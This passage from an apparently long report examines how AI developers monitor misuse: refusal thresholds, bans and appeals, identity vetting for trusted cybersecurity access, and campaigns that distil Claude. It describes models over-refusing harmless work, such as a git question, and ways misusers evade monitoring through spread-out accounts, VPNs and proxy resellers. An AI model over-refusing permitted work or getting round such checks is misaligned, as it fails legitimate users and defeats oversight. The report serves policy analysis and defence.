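For business customers whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests. A suspicious request can produce an error even after part of the answer has appeared, probably because there may be no stored conversation to review later and the system has to decide immediately. OpenAI still applies thresholds to these customers and can limit a user or a whole organisation. A system can count flags without keeping the text that caused them, but anyone who appeals then has little evidence to cite.

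On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable class of models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The requirement applied even to business customers who had previously had no retention. Anthropic later allowed some customers to use these models temporarily without retention, and it is developing a system that will let eligible businesses keep the data on cloud servers they control. It still runs its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems on all traffic, including that of customers whose data it doesn't store.

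### From accounts to requests, and partly back again

In early 2026, when a Codex user's account triggered the safeguards, OpenAI could send the user's requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. The user could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted-access programme. OpenAI recognised that this "may not be a good fit for everyone" and said it would move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

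Rerouting only the request that looks risky is a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistaken flag, because a programmer who triggers one by accident can carry on with the rest of the day's work. OpenAI can still count flags under this plan, since the system can decide how to answer each request separately and add the result to the account's record. Account-level checks also remained in use in June 2026, when OpenAI was still telling users that a complaint about a blocked answer would not immediately remove those checks from their account.

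With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced more gradual sanctions. An account that crosses a risk threshold may now get extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration, or an invitation to apply for trusted access before OpenAI restricts or bans it. These intermediate steps matter because the monitor has low precision, and a developer with weak evidence needs responses that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

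With GPT-6 Astra, an account's history also began to affect how the model answers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained it with a standard refusal boundary, which allows a good deal of dual-use security work, and a stricter one for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, which rules out most of that work. The monitoring system also takes in more context for these higher-risk accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a broader effort to make the safeguards work across conversations.

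The formula for precision in the first section explains why this can work. In an invented example, a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. If one in 1,000 requests from ordinary accounts is harmful, only about 4% of the flags on those accounts are correct. If one in ten requests from accounts that already look suspicious is harmful, about 82% of the flags are correct. The monitor's flags are therefore much more reliable on an account with a bad record, and it is reasonable to be stricter with that account.

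A mistaken risk rating could reinforce itself, though. Suppose OpenAI wrongly rates a security researcher as higher risk. The model then refuses work it would do for others, and the researcher rephrases the request and tries again. If the system counts those attempts as further evidence of risk, the rating will seem correct. A way for an account's rating to fall again would be the natural safeguard, but OpenAI has not described one.

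Astra is also harder to misuse than its predecessor, whichever account is used. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous family. OpenAI tested both models without monitors or other production safeguards. Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, which OpenAI had automated attackers write specifically to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had learned to refuse more than the jailbreaks it saw in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used to produce the training data.

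The extra caution also leads Astra to refuse more harmless requests. In an outside test of biology requests, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's checks would cause more friction than the company ultimately wants, and that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

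### Anthropic's process

Anthropic's process is broadly similar. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, built from versions of Claude, that each look for a particular kind of violation during a conversation. If one detects a possible attempt to write malware or spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude towards a safer answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account.

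One part of Anthropic's process may address the weakness in OpenAI's argument about later detection. To look for harmful cybersecurity use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal an unacceptable pattern in an account's activity even when each request looks acceptable. Anthropic's investigators also compare an account's activity with normal patterns, for instance to spot sudden spikes, and check it against outside information about threats. Such methods could find a misuser whom the real-time classifiers had missed, but how often they do so is unclear because Anthropic's description includes no detection rates.

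Anthropic restricts cybersecurity requests much as OpenAI does, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Work with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, stays blocked even for users who apply through the normal verification process. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, is blocked by default, but verified defenders can have the block lifted. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the customer's entire API account, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A business with many users can therefore receive a warning about conduct that involved none of its own staff.

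### Wrongful flags and appeals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It had banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

These totals are a poor measure of misuse for hacking because they cover every kind of violation, including the use of Claude from unsupported countries. The August 2025 edition listed only violations of Anthropic's usage policy as a reason for bans, and the January 2026 edition added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Some of the growth may therefore come from this wider definition, and some may come from automated mass sign-ups.

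Anthropic reversed about 10.6% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, compared with about 3.3% (1,700 of 52,000) in the previous six months. This could mean that more of the bans were mistaken, that reviewers became more generous, or that Anthropic worked through a backlog. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

If the reviewers' decisions were correct, the appeal figures give a rough range for the share of bans that were mistaken. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, the share is 0.37%, the proportion of all bans that were reversed. If mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, it is 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal than the owners of fake accounts. But some wrongly banned users will have opened an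 account with another company instead of appealing.

Users appeal to Anthropic through a form they reach by logging in with the banned account. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review even if their own accounts are in good standing. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal, and delay hurts a business that relies on the service. OpenAI users appeal through a link in the emailed notice, or through a separate form for warnings and closures if they can't access that email. OpenAI promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds, but its description of the process includes no totals to compare with Anthropic's.

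A safety check that slows a user down is much less serious than a ban, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check doesn't in itself mean the user has broken a rule. Users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can send support the time of the request, its ID and a short description of the task.

User complaints give some idea of what mistakes look like, although outsiders usually can't check them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs reports losing an account after pasting in candidates' résumés, which were presumably full of hacking terms. The recruiter appealed, received what looked like a standard rejection and doubted that a person had read the case. Another post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber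 Abuse enforcement*, describes a warning that didn't identify the prompt responsible, so the developer who received it didn't know what to avoid. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude blocking a question about configuration options for git, a common tool for tracking code changes.

A few such stories can't establish how often mistakes happen, but the developer's complaint points to a conflict that better classifiers alone won't remove. A warning that names the offending prompt helps an honest user change course or write a proper appeal, but it also shows someone misusing the model where the monitor's limits are. OpenAI and Anthropic could give fuller explanations to users who have verified their identity, since those users have more to lose if they exploit the information.

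## How does a developer know who is behind an account?

A banned user can often open another account with a new email address. Unless the developer recognises the user, the new account starts with a clean record. A developer can also fail to connect one person's accounts before any ban, as with the hypothetical misuser who spread 200 requests over 20 accounts.

A developer can look for signs that two accounts share an owner, or it can require users to prove their identity before using riskier capabilities. OpenAI does both, but it has published far more about verifying identity than about linking accounts.

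### Signs of a shared owner

OpenAI mentions controls against banned users who return under new identities, but doesn't name the signals those controls rely on. Online services commonly compare payment cards, devices, network addresses, hours of activity and the wording of messages. Any of these can match for innocent reasons. Families share cards and computers, thousands of students may share one university's network address, and colleagues may paste in the same template at the same hour. Someone who expects the checks can avoid many of them with a new card, a different device and a VPN, a service that hides the user's network address.

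Two matches are much stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. Suppose that 100 of a million new accounts belong to people the developer has already banned. Sixty of them use the same network address as a banned account, and so do 1,000 innocent accounts. A network match alone is then right about 6% of the time. Now suppose that 30 of the 60 also match on device. If only one innocent account in 10,000 matches on device, independently of the network, almost no innocent account will match on both, and the developer can be nearly certain. But people who share a banned user's home network may well share the family computer too. If 100 of the 1,000 innocent accounts also match on device for this reason, a double match is right only 23% of the time. In either case, requiring both matches misses 70 of the 100 accounts that belong to banned users.

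### When a business hides its users

Linking is harder still when the developer sees only a business and not the people who use its app. Safety identifiers, the codes that let OpenAI act against one end user and spare the rest, are meant to help. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells businesses to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that one person sent 50 requests without learning that person's name. But with a plain hash, anyone who has a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

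The identifier is only as reliable as the business's own records. If visitors don't log in, the business can send a session ID, but that ID may change with every visit, which breaks the link to the visitor's earlier activity. Businesses also choose their own codes, so OpenAI may not recognize a person it has blocked in one app when they use another. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and they carry over between its own APIs only if the business sends the same value to each.

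Some requests reach the developer through another company. According to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the cloud platform Vercel can forward identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, combines the customer's code for each user with other data and sends on only a hash. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that all requests from an account that lack a code share one identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone who shares it. OpenRouter also lets organisations register their users and mark them as deactivated, but this doesn't block a deactivated user's requests.

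Honest businesses have a good reason to send identifiers, which limits their risk to losing one user instead of their whole service. A dishonest reseller has an incentive to disguise its users. It could attach a new identifier to every request, making one heavy user look like thousands of people who each asked a single question. OpenAI could still notice the combined traffic and cut off the reseller, but any honest customers would lose access too.

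### Trusted access, from pilot to Daybreak

Verifying identity in advance avoids some of this guesswork. It provides evidence about a user's intent that the text of a request can't, though it doesn't settle what they intend. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the obstacles that restrictions on dual-use requests create for honest users. Researchers who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

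According to TechInformed, OpenAI said on 14 April that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer refusals for security work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three levels at that point: ordinary access, verified access to the same models with less friction, and GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers and organisations. GPT-5.4-Cyber could, for instance, help work out what a program does when its source code isn't available.

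In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference between them by how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
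|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it lifted only the blocks OpenAI's monitoring system adds around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. The requests were also a kind OpenAI reserves for Red, so the test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work. In June, OpenAI said the tier below its specialised model could handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows", but gave no measurement to support this.

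By the end of November, OpenAI was applying these rules:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Adults applying as individuals, businesses, governments | Approved business and enterprise organisations |
| Intended work | Sorting and checking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | These and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
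| Specialised security models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

A company's approval takes effect for a user only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak for that employee or project and it is also on for the request itself. This is a useful precaution, since an approved company may have thousands of staff who never need help with an exploit.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that the researcher sets. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and at first let only a small number of customers use it. API customers must also send their requests from a network address on an approved list, so a stolen access key would be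 of little use to a thief working from somewhere else.

### What OpenAI checks, and what can end access

Individuals go through a government ID check, the kind of identity check that banks make on new customers, and a review of signals such as device health. The verification company Persona runs the process, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

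These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what that person will do. Daybreak users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But the information OpenAI lists for applicants doesn't include proof of permission for each job, so OpenAI apparently relies on users' promises, its monitoring and the threat of losing access.

An attacker could also skip the vetting by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login system. Members need two secure ways to sign in, at least one of which must be a physical security key whose secret can't be copied to another device. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for the hardware key, then gave existing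 members until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, organisations could instead meet a lighter requirement by attesting that their own login system resists phishing.

Members can lose access if they turn off the stricter login, no longer have a suitable key or switch to a plan that doesn't qualify. They can also lose it for misuse, including frequently trying to get help with harmful actions. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's April plan includes milder steps such as lower quotas, a new identity check or a move to a lower tier.

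A person who fails verification may be offered another attempt, but support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This matters because OpenAI's process has already gone wrong. In August, members reported that their access had vanished. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user whose access had worked normally the day before reports being told that the account was ineligible or that its owner's identity couldn't be verified. A notice in another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, apparently from OpenAI staff, attributed the problem to a technical issue that affected a limited number of users. OpenAI has since apologised for an error in its verification process, but affected users had to apply again with no guarantee of success. It has not said whether the error had let in people who should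 have failed, or only disrupted people who had properly passed.

### How often does vetting fail?

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI lists three ways this layer could fail. Its identity vendor could make a mistake, a banned user could return under a new identity, or a malicious person could pass vetting and gain trusted access. OpenAI expects vetting to be a significant obstacle, but not to work every time. The card gives no rate for any of the three failures, and OpenAI's current guides to Daybreak don't report how many applicants the company rejects or how many members it later removes for misuse.

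Even a low failure rate in vetting might be worrying, because a single impostor who gets through gains so much. On OpenAI's test, an impostor who got into Red in August would have gone from a model that completed 1.5% of advanced requests to one that completed 95%. Monitoring after approval is the main safeguard against impostors, but their activity will be hard to tell from that of real penetration testers, who are paid to break into clients' systems and report the weaknesses.

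Outside companies add another point of failure. Ordinary Daybreak members may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. But in June OpenAI started a partner programme that lets vetted security vendors use its models in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that partners can now use either tier this way. Hospitals, schools and water companies often can't run such tools themselves, so the partners may be the only practical way to reach them. But TechInformed points out that this shifts more of the oversight to the intermediaries, and their tools attract attackers too. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which 26% of detections were abuse of remote-management software, which such firms use to look after clients' computers.

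### Anthropic's narrower circle

Anthropic began with a smaller group. In April 2026, it gave selected partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Choosing partners individually leaves far fewer accounts to verify and watch, but it is slow, and good defenders who aren't chosen can't use the model.

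In its April plan, OpenAI rejected both this approach and unrestricted release, and argued for wide access with tighter controls. The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small set of approved organisations. Both companies seem to have settled on offering a guarded model widely and limiting a more permissive one to few users.

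### Who pays for the checks

For many users, the most obvious drawback of identity verification is the loss of privacy. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user objects to providing a government ID and a video selfie on top of paying $2,400 a year. The check is voluntary in that people who decline can still use ChatGPT, but in early 2026 a programmer whose work kept triggering the safeguards had to verify to get the better model back.

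An identity vendor is also an attractive target because it handles documents from many companies' users. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum post from February, repeats an allegation that researchers found 53 megabytes of exposed source code connected to Persona. The post is poor evidence because it relies on an AI-written summary, and exposed source code does not mean that passports were exposed. If a vendor did leak face scans, though, the harm would be harder to undo than with stolen passwords, which users can change.

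Trusted users may also have to give up confidentiality. Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's prompts, and customers who want it need a separate agreement. A penetration tester's prompts may describe unfixed holes in a client's network, which the client would not want another company to store. The argument for keeping records is that past behaviour matters most when a model is most permissive. OpenAI partly addresses this conflict for GPT-6 Cyber by letting projects with zero retention use the model if they set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

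Independent researchers lose the most access. When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, it said both were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception. Blue is closed to people under 18 and people in some regions, and applicants need documents that the verification system accepts. OpenAI has also said it is restricting access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions, which will presumably exclude some honest researchers who live there.

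The login rules can exclude people by accident because Advanced Account Security isn't available on employer-managed accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April describes being excluded for this reason. Support suggested using a personal account, but the new account failed verification even though the identity check had succeeded.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford the contracts and leaves out the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on. The volunteers must then deal with the flaws that others find with their tools. The objection is serious because an attacker can exploit a flaw in a shared library wherever the library runs. OpenAI has promised $10 million in API credits, with preference for teams with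 a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and it reports the flaws it finds to the code's maintainers. These measures help, but OpenAI still chooses whom to help.

Opening the most permissive models to everyone would help attackers too, but even ordinary safeguards hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for moving quickly because defenders have a limited period to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. If that is right, restricted access is most valuable when it reaches many defenders early, and vetting that rejects honest researchers wastes some of that period.

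Deciding who counts as a defender also gives a private company unusual power over an entire profession, though OpenAI doesn't exercise it entirely alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's first release to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and told the government which partners were participating. Official involvement may add some accountability, but it could also worry researchers who work abroad or study flaws in government systems. Secrecy makes the vetting harder to evade, as it does with strike thresholds, but OpenAI could still let an independent reviewer examine rejected applications in confidence, so that honest applicants rejected by mistake would have recourse.

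## How far do account bans stop determined groups?

State hacking units, organised criminals and rival AI companies have the money, staff and motive to come back after a ban. Most of what outsiders know about how such groups respond comes from threat reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports are good evidence of what can happen but poor evidence of how often it happens.

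### Hacking, propaganda and fraud

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a largely automated espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports roughly 30 targets. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. The bans interrupted the campaign, but only the victims could remove the group from networks it had already entered, so they needed to be warned.

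Some attacks end long before a ten-day investigation could. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that in one of the paper's cases, an attacker starting with a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that waits for human review would probably come too late to stop an attack that fast.

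Influence operations last longer, so they reveal more about what groups do after a ban. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed an operation it called Stop News, which posted propaganda on websites posing as African and British news outlets and was apparently run by a Russian marketing company. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a second set of accounts that the company had banned for working on the same operation. The exposure had changed the group's methods. A French government agency found that the group used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta reported on the operation. But the group had also started making videos, using ChatGPT to write scripts and sometimes prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. By January 2025, the group's TikTok channel was showing an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. Few people watched, and the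 operation's main X account had 172 followers that August.

Other groups besides Stop News have come back. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists the operation STORM-2035 as "recidivist". Another group changed provider. In 2024, OpenAI banned the people behind an influence operation it called A2Z, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same people.

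A ban also does not affect a group's other accounts and tools. OpenAI banned a small network, possibly Chinese in origin, that was writing posts about politics in the Philippines and Hong Kong. Part of the network kept posting on X until the news site Philstar found it independently.

OpenAI says that large scam centres, too, very often try to start again after a disruption, with some changes to their behaviour. After WhatsApp banned one gang's fake investment groups, the gang, which was probably based in Cambodia, told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

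In October 2026, OpenAI reported its most far-reaching influence case in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes one operation from Russia and another from Iran. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who was behind it, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5 of a six-category scale for the reach of influence campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation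 at that level.

ChatGPT seems to have played a fairly small part in the Russian operation. In most cases, OpenAI saw the operators using it to write internal reports to a superior rather than material for the campaign. The ban took away a writing assistant, but the employees and contacts in Latin America didn't depend on ChatGPT.

The Iranian group used seven fake journalist identities and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare pitches to editors. The articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed it. Both groups used VPNs to get around OpenAI's regional restrictions, as did a pro-Russian cluster that OpenAI had banned in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).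 It is too early to know whether either group will return.

A ban sets a group back more when the model was doing more of its work. The hacking groups in OpenAI's October 2025 report gained speed and more fluent phishing emails, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave them new capabilities. This is reassuring about the models, but it also means that the bans mostly took away a convenience. That may be changing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. If this continues, a ban will interrupt more of an attack, but an account that Anthropic misses will also be able to do more harm.

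### How copying answers transfers skill

Distillation campaigns can be harder to police than hacking or propaganda because they can involve thousands of accounts and their requests are mostly harmless.

Researchers call the model in training the student and the one that supplies the answers the teacher. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It sends 100,000 bugs to Claude, stores the corrections, and trains its own model to predict each correction one token at a time. If *x* is the description of a bug and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens of Claude's answer, training changes the student's weights θ to reduce

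loss = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p*_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the next token of Claude's answer, given everything before it. The student's weights remain a different set of numbers from Claude's. But after training, corrections like Claude's have become likely outputs for the student, including for bugs that weren't among the 100,000.

Answers that show their reasoning are especially valuable because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. A company can also have the teacher model grade the student's own attempts, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring attempts more common.

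Distillation transfers only part of the teacher model's capabilities. The student model learns mainly what the questions covered, and it may be too small to match the teacher. It can also gain these capabilities without learning the teacher's refusals, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

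An account ban halfway through an attack may leave a hacker with nothing useful, but a company that has already collected half the answers it wanted from a model can still train on them.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

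| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
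| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata and infrastructure; the timing matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might be unremarkable for a business over several months. Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. It also says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms.

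Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese companies distilling Claude went through proxy services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

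Lawfare describes the market behind these services. Suppliers provide fake identity documents, local payment systems and non-Chinese phone numbers that can receive verification texts. If the documents fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person. The customers include AI companies and ordinary Chinese users, whom American AI services exclude. Those users help pay for the infrastructure, so it could survive even if every distiller stopped buying.

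Banning accounts sooner makes such a network more expensive to run, as an example with invented numbers shows. The number of accounts in use is roughly the number opened per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. If the network opens 100 a day and each lasts 35 days, it has 3,500 in use. If the developer learns to ban accounts after five days, the number falls to 500, and the network would have to open 700 a day to get back to 3,500. At $20 an account, its daily bill would rise from $2,000 to $14,000. A small reseller might give up at that price, but a large AI company could probably afford it.

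The campaigns continued after Anthropic exposed them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed further distillation since February to seven Chinese labs, again including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that peak rate, they could have matched the three earlier campaigns' combined total in about six days.

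At its peak, the traffic averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day per account. Anthropic could set a lower daily limit, but at 200, for example, the same traffic would need 15,000 accounts, fewer than the proxy network in the February case was already running. A limit that low would also hinder honest customers who run automated software.

Anthropic also alleges, according to CyberScoop, that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. These requests come from real people with their own tasks, so they are unlikely to have the repetitive structure that helped expose the earlier campaigns. The practice also sent Anthropic data that the customers had not agreed to share. A company can avoid opening accounts by buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities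 over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

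If the dates are right, DeepSeek's campaign against American developers was more than a year old when Anthropic published its February findings. The advisory also implies that the publicity did not stop Moonshot. It says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, four months after publicly accusing Moonshot. Anthropic's September report is broadly consistent with this, since it says one distillation case involved the company's most capable class of models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

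However, some details in the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, so anyone can collect its answers without an OpenAI account. These oddities are a reason for caution about the finer details, though they don't refute the main accusation.

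The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. They suggest comparing each subscriber's usage with what they pay, because the companies are said to share premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. All of these signs could also come from an honest customer with heavy usage, such as a start-up that may use a new account at full capacity on its first day.

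Another recommendation is that developers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful as training data. A ban lets the other side know immediately that it needs a new account, and this approach avoids that. According to the agencies, however, the companies collecting the answers already test their quality to spot such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. Subtle changes are also unfair to customers suspected by mistake, who would pay for worse answers without knowing it and would have no notice to appeal against.

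The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their observations, since a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each. By February, Anthropic had begun sharing technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. It had also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters abused most often.

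### The dispute over theft

China rejects the accusations. In April 2026, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale reports that by September China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to deeper unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models.

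People who accept Anthropic's account of the facts can still disagree about whether distillation is theft. Fortune (2026) framed the February accusations as a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The companies that collected Claude's answers did not take its weights, and Anthropic still has everything it had before. Critics can add that American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

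Anthropic objects that the companies got the answers by using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its regional restrictions. Just Security bases the case for government action mainly on national security, because the extracted capabilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems. Another concern is that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million could mislead the public, since the agencies say it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure had helped convince markets that a frontier model could be built very cheaply.

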